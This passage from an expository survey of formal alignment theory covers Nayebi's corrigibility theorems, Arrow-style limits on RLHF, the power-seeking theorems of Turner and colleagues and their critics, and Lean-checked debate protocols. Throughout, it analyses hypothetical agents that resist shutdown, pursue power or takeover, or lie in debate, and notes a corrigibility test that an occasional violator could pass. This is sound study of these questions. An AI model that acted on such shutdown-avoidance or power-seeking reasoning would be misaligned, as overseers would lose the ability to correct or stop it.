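- **Patience.** Each margin must exceed $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by the largest task score. Nayebi's appendix says that suitable weights exist for $\gamma$ up to 1/3 at best, and suggests clipping rewards for more patient agents. The limit is actually below 1/9, because $\Delta_3$ is at most the fourth weight and the sum is more than four times that weight. Such an agent cares less than a ninth as much about the next round as about this one.
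- **Length.** The bound on failure grows roughly as $\gamma^{-T}$. For $\gamma = 0.05$ and ten rounds, it multiplies the error by about 500 billion. A separate bound covers gradual loss of control when the agent commits no failures, but over ten rounds it guarantees only that the probability of complete loss is at most 95%.
- **Benefit.** The theorem promises that the human gains on balance only if the task score, at its worst, is at least as high as the maximum score. This is possible only if the agent always achieves the maximum, and in that case the permitted error is zero.

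The proof for several rounds also has a gap. Nayebi compares the agent with a corrected version that waits whenever the original would have acted. He subtracts the largest possible change in later rewards without multiplying it by the probability that there was anything to correct, and then continues as if he had. This is easy to fix because later rounds can differ only if there was a correction. Although a proof assistant would have rejected the original step, it would have accepted the theorem about benefit, which is true but almost vacuous. Assuming that shutdown is worth exactly 0 would make that theorem more informative.

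Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. He argues that an efficient test can certify that the probability of a violation over a limited number of steps is zero. But the test runs the agent repeatedly and passes it if the estimated violation rate is below a quarter, so an agent that violates corrigibility in one run out of ten would usually pass.

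### The vigilant overseer

An agent can wait for approval every time and still do harm. Nayebi gives the example of a human overseer who approves everything. If an action is worth −2 to her and shutdown is worth −1, she still approves the action when the agent asks, and loses 2 instead of 1. To prove that the overseer benefits, Nayebi therefore assumes "vigilance", which means that she chooses shutdown whenever her evidence, including the agent's messages, implies that going ahead would be worse. He also assumes that shutdown isn't harmful on average.

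In the off-switch example, Nayebi's agent always asks, whatever the human's error rate $e$, so she gets $8 - 12e$. If she approves everything, she gets 4, the same as if the agent had never asked. If she errs more than two-thirds of the time, she would be better off without the agent. The 2016 robot would have started acting without asking her at a much lower error rate. Nayebi's theorem about deference no longer assumes that the human is competent, but his theorem about benefit still does.

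Researchers can measure an overseer's vigilance much as they measure a monitor's detection rate, by planting harmful proposals among harmless ones. A good result might not last if the overseer has to review thousands of proposals a day. The model includes no penalty for using her attention, although the agent asks her before every action.

In the 2025 abstract, Nayebi called the work the first "implementable" framework for corrigibility. Nayebi describes the theorems more accurately in the 2026 version, calling the work the first complete formal solution "in the off-switch game" and adding that it isn't a turn-key solution for current language models.

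### Annotators as voters

All these games have a single human with one set of preferences, but companies train language models on the judgements of many people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of answers. The developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, which scores answers, and then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

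*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to this process. If a rule for combining annotators' rankings satisfies Arrow's other conditions, it gives all the authority to one annotator. The paper also applies Amartya Sen's theorem that no rule can work for all preferences, respect unanimity, and guarantee more than one person a say over their own affairs.

In Sen's example, a prude and a libertine share a copy of a scandalous novel. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine read it. The libertine most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread. If each decides about his own reading, the prude's decision ranks "nobody" above "the prude", and the libertine's ranks "the libertine" above "nobody". But both men rank "the prude" above "the libertine", which completes a cycle.

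Whether real annotators satisfy the conditions of these theorems is less clear. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) compares voting with RLHF and discusses how the differences affect well-known results. One obvious difference is that Arrow's voters rank all the options, whereas annotators usually compare only a few pairs. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so someone who compares one of them has revealed very little. The developer fills in the rest with a statistical assumption, usually the Bradley–Terry model. In this model the probability that an annotator prefers answer x to answer y is

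$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_x-r_y)}},$$

where $r_x$ and $r_y$ are the two scores.

Arrow's theorem also assumes that voters' preferences can take any form. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features, which limits the possible rankings. If length is the only feature, answers of 100, 200 and 300 words can be ranked only in that order, in reverse, or as all tied. If annotators also rank answers this way, majority voting can't produce a cycle. But two features allow every ranking of three answers, unless the answers lie on a line when plotted by those features. Real reward models use thousands of features, so this restriction probably does little to avoid Arrow's theorem.

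The reward model gives each answer a number, so its ranking can't contain a cycle. The ranking normally has no dictator either, so it must violate another of Arrow's conditions. Ge and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model and broad generalizations of it violate basic axioms of social choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that this kind of training can amount to a rule like the Borda count, which violates Arrow's independence condition.

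If annotators compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores make each answer's expected number of wins equal its actual number, so the answer with the most wins, which are the same as Borda points, gets the highest score. In the earlier Borda example, three annotators rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The reward model puts B first, although most of the annotators prefer A to B. If the developer never asks anyone to compare B with C, the model puts A first. The developer's choice of pairs can therefore change the result even when the annotators' preferences stay the same.

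People who think independence is unreasonable won't see its violation as a defect. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points to the large literature on weakening Arrow's conditions and to methods that use approvals or grades instead of rankings. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) discusses replacing rankings with numerical rewards for each user. As Sen showed, this avoids Arrow's impossibility result only if the rewards are comparable between people.

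Pooled comparisons don't supply such numbers. If 73% of labels favour x over y, the Bradley–Terry model gives x a score about 1 higher, whether every annotator slightly prefers x and often wavers, or 73% of them firmly prefer x and the rest firmly prefer y. Developers could distinguish these cases by asking each person the same question several times, but this would measure how consistent each person's choices are, which isn't quite the same as how much they care.

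Finally, the annotators may not be the people whose preferences matter. The *Survey* notes that a reward model trained on labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors doesn't represent society's preferences. Arrow's theorem takes the list of voters as given, so it can't help a developer decide whom to include. Once the developer has decided, polling those people can show how far their judgements differ from the annotators'.

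## Power-seeking theorems and the choice of environment model, 2019 to 2026

The robot in the off-switch game has the same goals as its user, but many worries about AI concern agents with other goals, which may not be known in advance. Omohundro's point about self-preservation is one case of instrumental convergence. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated this idea as the claim that some intermediate aims help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Marvin Minsky, for example, imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computers in order to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Critics replied that people who worry about such machines are projecting human instincts onto them.

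In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to settle with a theorem whether optimal agents tend to seek power. They broadened the theorem considerably before presenting it at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2021. Its main critics have disputed its model of the agent's environment, its definition of "most" goals, whether it covers the right sort of agent, and how much anyone can conclude from it, but not the proof.

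### The theorem in its smallest case

The theorem is about Markov decision processes, which have a finite list of states, a list of actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent receives that number at each step it spends there. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total discounted reward.

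Suppose an agent must choose between "off" and "on". "Off" leads to a shutdown state that it can never leave. "On" leads to a room with three doors, and behind each door is a state in which the agent stays forever. An extremely patient agent cares only about where it ends up, so it heads for whichever of the four end states has the highest reward. If each state's reward comes independently from the same continuous distribution, the highest reward is equally likely to be in any of the four. Avoiding shutdown is therefore best for 3/4 of reward functions.

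A less patient agent gives a different figure. Let the rewards be uniform between 0 and 1, so that shutdown's reward is below any number $m$ with probability $m$. Staying on is worth $(1-\gamma)$ times the room's reward plus $\gamma$ times the best of the three others, as an average per step. The share of reward functions for which staying on is optimal is the mean of this quantity:

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2} + \frac{3\gamma}{4} = \frac12 + \frac{\gamma}{4}.$$

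It rises from 1/2 for an agent that looks only one step ahead to 3/4 for a very patient one.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $D$ is a probability distribution over reward functions, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total reward that an optimal policy collects from $s$ under $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't change where it already is, and the fraction in front converts the total into a per-step average. With uniform rewards, the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, the mean of a single draw, and the room has 3/4, the mean of the highest of three draws.

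POWER depends on the choice of the distribution $D$. If $D$ contains only the goal of being shut down, the shutdown state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on choosing one distribution, and they used the symmetry of the environment to get it.

If a reward function gives 10 to shutdown and 3, 2 and 1 to the states behind the doors, swapping the rewards of shutdown and the first door makes staying on optimal. The same swap works for every reward function that makes shutdown optimal, and it never turns two different functions into the same one. So among the 24 ways to assign these four numbers, at least as many make staying on optimal as make shutdown optimal (18 and 6, respectively).

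The general theorem requires the larger set of options to "contain a copy" of the smaller one, meaning that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns everything the agent could do after "off" into something it could do after "on". For very patient agents, only the places where they can end up need to match. In Pac-Man, for example, dying at once leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leads to thousands of possible endings.

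"Most" here means that, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements make the agent keep its options open as make it give them up. All rearrangements count equally, however strange the goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, and later add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

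### Which environments qualify

In 2021, Ofer, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, reported spending more than 40 hours on the paper. Ofer complained that it gave no simple description of the environments it covered, and offered some awkward cases.

One example is a one-way street with five places. A car can stay at any of them or drive on, but it can't go back, and the last place counts as shutdown. With uniform rewards and a very patient driver, the first place has a POWER of 5/6 because all five are still within reach. Driving on leaves four, with a POWER of 4/5. But the first place is the best of the five for only a fifth of goals, so for the other four-fifths the optimal policy is to drive on and lose POWER. Alexander Turner, the paper's lead author, replied that four-fifths of goals also make the car stop before the last place, as the theorem predicts. Both the objection and the reply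 are correct, since the theorem is about where patient agents end up, and "optimal policies tend to seek power" is a loose summary of it. Turner agreed that the paper should explain its condition more clearly.

Another case is a version of Pac-Man in which a ghost moves at random. A player who dies at once reaches one final screen for certain, but a player who stays alive can't be certain of reaching any particular one, because the ghosts' positions are part of the screen. Swapping labels can't turn a certain result into a random one, so the theorem doesn't apply, though most goals may still favour survival. Turner and colleagues concede that irregular randomness can make their condition hard to meet.

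Ofer also noticed that an early version of the paper claimed to have shown that farsighted optimal agents will usually acquire resources. This was a problem of statement fidelity, since the English sentence went further than the theorem. Turner and colleagues corrected it, and the later version calls the claim a conjecture.

### The action log

Ofer's most important objection was about what a "state" should include. Suppose we attach a device whose only effect is to record every action the agent chooses, even after shutdown, and we count the record as part of the state. In the example with three doors, an agent that picks "off" now chooses again among three actions, which differ only in the record they leave. There are now three end states after "off" and three after "on". If rewards are still independent, the probability that the best end state comes after "on" falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

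Making the agent's life longer doesn't change the result. After five further choices among three actions, there are $3^5 = 243$ possible logs whether the agent stays on or shuts down, so staying on is still optimal for 1/2 of goals. If the log stopped at shutdown, staying on would lead to 243 possible end states and shutting down to only one, and staying on would be optimal for more than 99% of goals.

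The theorem holds in both models. With the permanent log, each side contains a copy of the other, so the theorem implies only that the vote is tied. Neither proof shows which model describes a real robot.

Ofer concluded that assigning an independent reward to every state is a poor way to represent "most goals", because adding an inert log shouldn't make instrumental convergence disappear. Ofer preferred to give more weight to goals that are simple to describe, and did not conclude that machines will accept shutdown. The log is not entirely artificial either. If the laws of nature are deterministic and reversible, the present state of the world already contains, in principle, a record of most of what happened before.

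Turner accepted the arithmetic but defended the original goals, which we can carry over to the new model by making their rewards independent of the log. Each goal then gives all three shutdown states the same reward, and the share returns to 3/4. Getting 1/2 requires goals that reward particular log contents for their own sake, such as "left, left, right". Turner thought that the goals people might want to give a machine have more structure than that. He also found the log unnatural, because a real security camera can't record the decisions of a robot that has been blown up. Ofer answered that shutdown might only mean locking the robot's controls in a box, where it goes on making choices that affect nothing outside.

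We can put both positions into one formula. Suppose a fraction $q$ of goals ignore the log and the rest give every logged state an independent reward. The share of goals for which staying on is optimal is then

$$\frac{3}{4}q + \frac12(1-q) = \frac12 + \frac{q}{4}.$$

If $q$ is 0.8, the share is 0.7. Turner seems right that $q$ should be high for any machine that people would want to build. But the high share then depends on a premise about which goals machines will have, which isn't part of the theorem. That premise is at least partly factual, since researchers can study what trained systems pursue. A share of 1/2 wouldn't be reassuring either, because the off switch would work for only half of all goals.

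*The Veto Variable* avoids the dispute by not using a distribution over goals. It derives the direction of an agent's incentive, but not its size, from premises about whether the agent persists. The paper acknowledges that the direction alone establishes an incentive but doesn't predict what the agent will do.

### Are optimal policies the right thing to study?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to a different premise. He thought it was a mistake to study optimal policies, because in anything like the real world they would be impossibly complex and need infinite computing power. The optimal policy for a human would probably include being born with vast knowledge, which doesn't help predict what people do.

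Turner compared his work to a physicist's model of a spherical cow rolling downhill. Someone who understands the sphere can then ask which of its differences from a real cow matter. Ngo replied that this cow had infinite mass, so the model really predicted that the cow would swallow the hill. He meant that some idealizations replace the thing we care about with something else. He compared an optimal policy to a cheat sheet, which he distinguished from skill at a task.

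Turner also had an argument that didn't require perfect agents. We can see that most goals are easier to achieve if the agent stays on, so a capable but flawed agent presumably can too. Similarly, he could predict that Garry Kasparov wouldn't let him win a chess game in two moves, even though he couldn't predict Kasparov's opening move.

The example with three doors supports Turner on this point. Suppose the agent misjudges the reward of each of the four end states by an independent random amount, drawn from the same distribution. Each end state is still equally likely to get the highest estimate, so the agent avoids shutdown 3/4 of the time, just as it would with perfect judgement. But an agent that chooses at random between "on" and "off" shuts down half the time, and one that has learned to obey shutdown orders shuts down whenever it is told to. The result depends on the agent choosing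 between final outcomes, with goals spread evenly over them.

Ngo also objected that the goals a neural network learns may be nothing like a random sample of reward functions. Training might, for instance, be very good at producing agents that follow rules and very bad at producing ones that plan towards outcomes. Turner called this a good point, but separate from the complaint about optimality.

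Turner later added a note to the exchange, saying that Ngo had been "very right" and that ignoring him had made the work "way less impactful". In 2023, Turner commented on another power-seeking theorem, which assumed that training picks a goal at random from all those consistent with the rewards given. He objected that trained networks don't behave this way, and wrote that he regretted "each of the thousands of hours" he had spent on power-seeking. He didn't withdraw the mathematics, and still thought we could learn something interesting from it about agents with internal goals and plans.

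### From optimal to retargetable

By then Turner had removed the assumption of optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) covers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and chooses between a small set of outcomes A and a larger set B. The procedure is called retargetable from A to B if some way of rearranging settings turns every setting that leads to A into one that leads to B. The pairing argument from the earlier theorem still works, so at least as many rearrangements lead to B as to A. If there are $n$ such ways of rearranging settings and no two ever produce the same setting, at least $n$ times as many rearrangements lead to B as to A.

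In Turner and Tadepalli's example, Pac-Man can be killed by a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Two of the six orders make death best, and the other four make staying alive best. Turner and Tadepalli also show that in the small environment from the earlier paper, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of the rearrangements of every reward function, whereas the earlier theorem guaranteed only half.

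The new theorem covers agents that maximize their utility and agents that pick a final outcome at random. Picking an outcome at random still takes some competence. Turner and Tadepalli compare it to driving to a random destination, which is very different from turning the steering wheel at random.

Whether a training method is retargetable depends partly on how well it explores. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player collects items such as keys and swords from a series of dangerous rooms. An early learning algorithm called DQN never finds the way out of the first room, so no change to the rewards can make it leave. A better algorithm might stay in the first room when a key is worth more than a sword, but leave to fetch the sword when their values are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because people want systems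 that can learn many different tasks. Researchers can test whether a given algorithm is retargetable by changing the rewards and retraining it.

The theorem still counts every rearrangement equally, and its conclusion still depends on what we rearrange. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If rewards depend on the final outcome, most rearrangements make climbing down optimal, because survival leads to more outcomes. If rewards depend only on the first move, four-fifths of the rearrangements make some other move optimal, and the player dies. The dispute about the action log therefore arises even in a game without a log. Turner and Tadepalli say that an agent retargetable only over its actions seems less worrying but also less useful. That is an economic reason, separate from the theorem, to expect developers to build agents that can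 be retargeted over outcomes.

### Is reward what a trained agent wants?

The 2019 paper treated the reward function as the agent's goal. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that this misunderstands reinforcement learning. The training program uses reward to adjust the network, so that whatever the network did just before a reward becomes more likely in similar situations. The network can improve this way without representing reward or having it as a goal.

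Turner imagines someone who presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the parts of the network that recognize rubbish and carry it to the bin. The robot may eventually work out that the button changes its network. But training has never strengthened any tendency to seek button presses, so Turner sees no reason for the robot to seize the button.

Some theorems appear to contradict Turner, because they guarantee that a learning algorithm will, under certain conditions, arrive at a policy that maximizes reward. Turner answers that the theorems are valid, but real agents don't explore in the way they require. If they did, a learning algorithm could force a person to become a drug addict, since the reward from drugs would eventually spread back through all the steps needed to get them. An AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself.

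Turner later limited his argument to methods that adjust the policy directly, without using a model of the world to plan. He also said he hadn't tried to analyze what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model, as it now usually does. Critics replied that even the simpler methods can produce a network that plans how to get reward, because such planning may earn the most reward in training. Neither side can settle this by argument alone, and in 2026 researchers took it up with new theorems and experiments.

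If Turner is right, we can't conclude that most trained agents will avoid shutdown just because most reward functions make avoiding it optimal. We would also need a premise about how training turns rewards into goals. Turner and Tadepalli offer one, which they label as speculation: different rewards will give an advanced agent different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities.

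Part of Turner's essay relies on instrumental convergence. He argues that a robot that cares about rubbish will avoid turning itself into one that cares about the button, because less rubbish would then reach the bin. The same reasoning leads people to expect a machine to protect its goals from its designers.

### Tarsney's decision trees

The philosopher Christian Tarsney thought there was something right about instrumental convergence, but that the existing theorems assumed too much about rewards and environments. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) uses decision trees in which choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. The agent maximizes its expected utility. Tarsney assumes that its utility function is drawn at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function in advance, and gives zero probability to complete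 indifference. In his framework, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes.

He proves that if one option offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. For example, if we change the three-door example so that an agent that stays on can still shut itself down later, staying on offers all four outcomes. If shutdown is the agent's favourite, which happens 1/4 of the time, it is indifferent between shutting down now and later, so it tosses a coin. It therefore stays on with probability 3/4 + 1/8 = 7/8. If the extra lotteries expand what the agent can do in every direction, as money or computing power roughly might, it is certain to choose the more powerful option.

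This result depends on which outcomes count as the same, although it doesn't involve swapping states. If the environment model includes an action log, shutting down now and shutting down later leave different records. An agent that stays on can then no longer reach every outcome it could have reached by shutting down now, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Real choices usually mean giving up some possibilities to gain others, so Tarsney also compares options after relabelling the outcomes, but the results are weaker. Suppose going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while going down allows a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery from going up into one of the two from going down, so going down offers more by this comparison. But an agent goes down only if it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1, which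 is no more likely than the reverse.

His negative result is more important for the debate. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options in such a way that random agents always tend to choose the higher-ranked one. Take four outcomes and two options:

- "Protect" lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3.
- "Promote" lets the agent raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6.

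An agent that is easy to please assigns utility 1 to three of the four outcomes and 0 to the other. It gets 1 from "protect" and 5/6 from "promote". An agent that is hard to please assigns utility 1 to one outcome and 0 to the others, so it gets 1/3 from "protect" and 1/2 from "promote". Both populations of agents treat the outcomes symmetrically, but they choose differently. In general, an agent prefers "protect" if the utilities of its second and third favourite outcomes add up to more than those of its best and worst. If the four utilities are independent and uniform, that happens exactly half the time.

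Better mathematics can't remove the premise about goals that Ofer and Turner disagreed over, because for some choices nobody can say which option a random agent will tend to take without knowing something about where its goals came from.

Tarsney thinks the positive results matter more if an AI has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, meaning that it could bring about any outcome it liked. Suppose its utilities for four outcomes are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and that doing nothing gives it an equal chance of each, for an expected utility of 0.5. An attempt to gain absolute power leads to the best outcome if it succeeds and the worst if it fails. If the attempt fails with probability $p$, its expected utility is $0.8 - 0.6p$, so the AI will try if $p$ is below 1/2. If it could already be sure of the outcome with utility 0.6, it would try only if $p$ was below 1/3. The same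 theorems predict much less in a world with many competing powers, where the attempt is riskier and peaceful life is more attractive.

An agent can have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends, all very deferential, ordering a pizza. Any one of them could choose the toppings, so each has absolute power over the pizza. He expects power to be at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he doesn't prove it.

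### Thorstad on the missing steps

Ofer, Ngo and Turner himself had all attacked premises. The philosopher David Thorstad mainly objects that, even if the premises are granted, the conclusion is too weak to support the argument that AI might permanently disempower humanity. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve many different goals. The second is that many agents will pursue power. The strongest, which the argument about risk needs, is that they will pursue it to a degree that would be catastrophic for humanity if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

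The shutdown theorem doesn't prove this last claim. An agent that resists shutdown may be pursuing something harmless or even admirable, and resisting shutdown isn't the same as taking over. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents. This gap seems to be Thorstad's strongest point, and a theorem that covers more agents might close it.

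Thorstad also gives an example much like Ofer's log. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent does nothing but count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has nine permanent states and there are still three behind the doors, then staying out of Dreamland is best for only 3/12, or 1/4, of reward functions. Thorstad sees two possible responses. If real agents would walk into Dreamland, engineers have an easy way to make them harmless. If real agents would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, then we can infer little about their behavior from the number of states, and this applies to ordinary shutdown as well.

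Turner's reply to Ofer suggests answering the second half of this dilemma by counting only differences that goals are likely to be about, and few goals are about sheep. But someone has to choose those differences before counting, and the theorem doesn't determine which to choose.

Thorstad's last objection is to the counting itself. Suppose he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to rearrange the four values, and 18 of them would make him a criminal, the same 3/4 as in the example with three doors. But this doesn't mean he was lucky to turn out decent, because his upbringing didn't shape his values at random. Adding more possible crimes would increase the count without making him any more dangerous.

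Thorstad thinks the same may be true of AI systems, whose designers and training data also favour some values over others. In an earlier version of the argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he objected that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, and so show at most that designers should use some judgement. He added that the agents are supposed to be clever enough to overpower humanity but unable to understand or respond to the reasons against doing so.

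This shows that the share of rearrangements isn't an estimate of the probability that a real system will seek power, but it doesn't show that the probability is low. As evidence that language models understand such reasons, Thorstad reports that when he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and explained why. That is good evidence that the model can recognize an atrocity when someone describes one, but much weaker evidence about how an agent would act on its own, over a long task, when the harm was less obvious.

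Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random. On his account, the argument about risk needs two further premises: that nobody can be very confident before deployment that training has removed a default tendency to seek power, and that a superhuman agent with this tendency would be dangerous. He defends neither premise, and says it is unclear how hard alignment will be. But he adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

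## Alignment results checked in Lean, 2023 to 2026

Nayebi's agent asks a human overseer before it acts, but an overseer can judge only what she understands. If an AI system drafts a 500-page contract or a large program, she may not have time to check all of it. Researchers call the problem of supervising such work scalable oversight. One proposed solution is to have two AI systems debate in front of her. Supporters of debate have been proving theorems about it since 2018, and one of them checked a theorem in Lean in 2023.

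### Debate before a human judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other. Both answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system said the most useful true things, and training rewards the winner.

In one example, two debaters advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess the last claim that the debaters still dispute, rather than compare every destination in the world.

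The 2018 theorem replaces the judge with a fast computer program and assumes that both debaters play perfectly. If the program receives one answer and no reply, it can settle questions whose answers are easy to check once found. Each extra turn lets it settle harder questions. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

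Suppose, for example, that Alice claims there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She must also say how many are below 500. The true counts are 95 below 500 and 73 above, so she is wrong about at least one half, and Bob picks one she got wrong. They keep halving the range, and after about ten rounds Alice is making a false claim about a single number, which the judge can test. A range of $2^n$ numbers takes about $n$ rounds.

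Irving and colleagues called these results analogies. Their proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they said that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. Their theorem also gives the debaters unlimited computing power. Bob needs the correct counts to know which half contains Alice's error, but no computer could calculate them for a range of $2^{200}$ numbers, so no real opponent could expose her lie.

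### Checking one step of a long argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved a theorem in which the honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computation. In exchange, the theorem covers only arguments that a person could in principle check from beginning to end.

The debate protocol treats a task as a procedure with $T$ steps, some of which require a human to answer a yes-or-no question. If the human always answers a given question the same way, Alice writes out every step, Bob points to one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The judge therefore answers at most one question, however long the procedure is.

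Real people's answers do vary, so the main theorem gives each question a probability that a person will say yes. It counts a claim as true if the full procedure would accept it more than two-thirds of the time, and as false if the procedure would accept it less than one-third of the time. The debate goes through the steps in order:

1. Alice states the probability that the next step will come out as yes.
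2. Alice and Bob each pick a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If either of them picked at random, the result is random.
3. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, the step counts as a yes. Otherwise it counts as a no.
4. Bob can challenge Alice's probability. The debate then stops, and the verifier puts the question to people many times. Alice loses if the share who say yes is too far from her number, and otherwise she wins.
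5. If Bob never challenges, the last step gives the verdict.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, excluding any study with a clear flaw. Alice leaves one out and says that a person would call it flawed with probability 3/4. If Bob challenges her, raters look at only that study, and Alice wins if about three-quarters of them call it flawed.

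If the claim is true, an honest Alice wins at least 3/5 of the time. If it is false and Bob is honest, Alice wins at most 2/5 of the time. Taking the majority verdict of about 130 debates raises the 3/5 to 99%.

The number of questions that people must answer depends on how sensitive the procedure is to small changes in their answers. Write $O$ for the real judge, $O'$ for any other judge, $z$ for a question and $M$ for the procedure. The theorem requires a number $K$ such that

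$$\left|\Pr[M^{O}=1]-\Pr[M^{O'}=1]\right| < K\,\max_z\left|\Pr[O(z)=1]-\Pr[O'(z)=1]\right|.$$

For the final probability to be right to within 0.1, Alice's probabilities must be right to within $0.1/K$. Measuring a probability that precisely takes roughly $100K^2$ answers, so the theorem's bound on the number of questions grows as $K^2$ and doesn't depend on $T$.

With the much larger constants printed in the paper, people would have to answer the challenged question about 19.9 million times for $K=1$. A sharper standard inequality would cut this to about 3.3 million. The paper's bound is too loose for planning an experiment. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the amount of human judgement is "constant", they mean only that it doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

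A bigger problem is that $K$ can grow with the length of the argument. One of the paper's motivating examples is a contract in which a misplaced comma could cost millions. Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages, and the procedure accepts it only if a rater approves every one. A correct contract always passes if raters always approve correct passages, but it passes only 37% of the time if they approve each one 99.9% of the time. So $K$ must be at least 632, $K^2$ is about 400,000, and it would be easier to have people read the whole contract.

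We can repair this by having the procedure ask 15 raters about each passage and take the majority view. If raters judge each passage correctly 90% of the time, $K$ falls to about 11. The theorem is now more useful, but it relies on the raters making their mistakes independently.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's work differently, by how much of the debate the judge has to read. It proves that for any problem in a class slightly larger than PSPACE, the number of bits the judge has to read grows only as the logarithm of the question's length. The judge in this theorem is again a computer program.

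### What the Lean proof covers

Irving formalized the main theorem and released the code on the day the paper came out. In the forum post *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) called the theorem fairly simple and the paper a "baby step". The paper gives learning Lean 4 as the main purpose of the exercise and advises readers who are unsure about the constants to trust the ones in the Lean version.

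The code represents the human judge as an oracle, which is anything that takes a list of bits and answers yes with some probability. The definition doesn't require the oracle to be human or its answers to be sensible. If the oracle were a coin toss, the theorem would still guarantee that the debate usually reaches the verdict that a long series of tosses would have favoured.

The code's public description, Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, lists several differences from the paper. The Lean version requires $K$ to work only for the question under debate, whereas the paper requires it to work for all questions at once. This makes the Lean theorem slightly stronger. Other parts of the paper's argument are missing or simplified:

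| Part of the argument | Place in the Lean version |
|---|---|
| The honest debater wins at least 3/5 of the time | Proved |
| The number of questions each participant asks | Proved |
| The random numbers that Alice and Bob pick together | Replaced by an outside source of randomness |
| Memory, and computing time apart from questions | Left out |
| A small value of $K$ | A premise |
| The debaters' ability to predict people's answers | Built into the model, since they can consult the same oracle |
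| Whether training produces an honest debater | Absent |
| Whether people's answers are right | Absent |

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard saw "completeness 3/5 and soundness 3/5" in the announcement and asked whether these were marks out of five. Irving replied that they were probabilities of success and only had to be above 1/2. Soundness is 2/5 in the paper, where it is the probability that a false claim wins, and 3/5 in the Lean version, where it is the probability that a false claim loses. The two versions agree, but a reader has to know both conventions to see that.

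### When the judge is wrong

Suppose the question at one step is whether a study used the right statistical test. The correct answer is no, but 90% of raters share a misconception and say yes. Alice has to give "yes" a probability close to 0.9, because Bob can challenge her and win if she reports that the test was almost certainly wrong. "Honest" in this theorem means correctly predicting what people will say, which is the same as telling the truth only when people are right.

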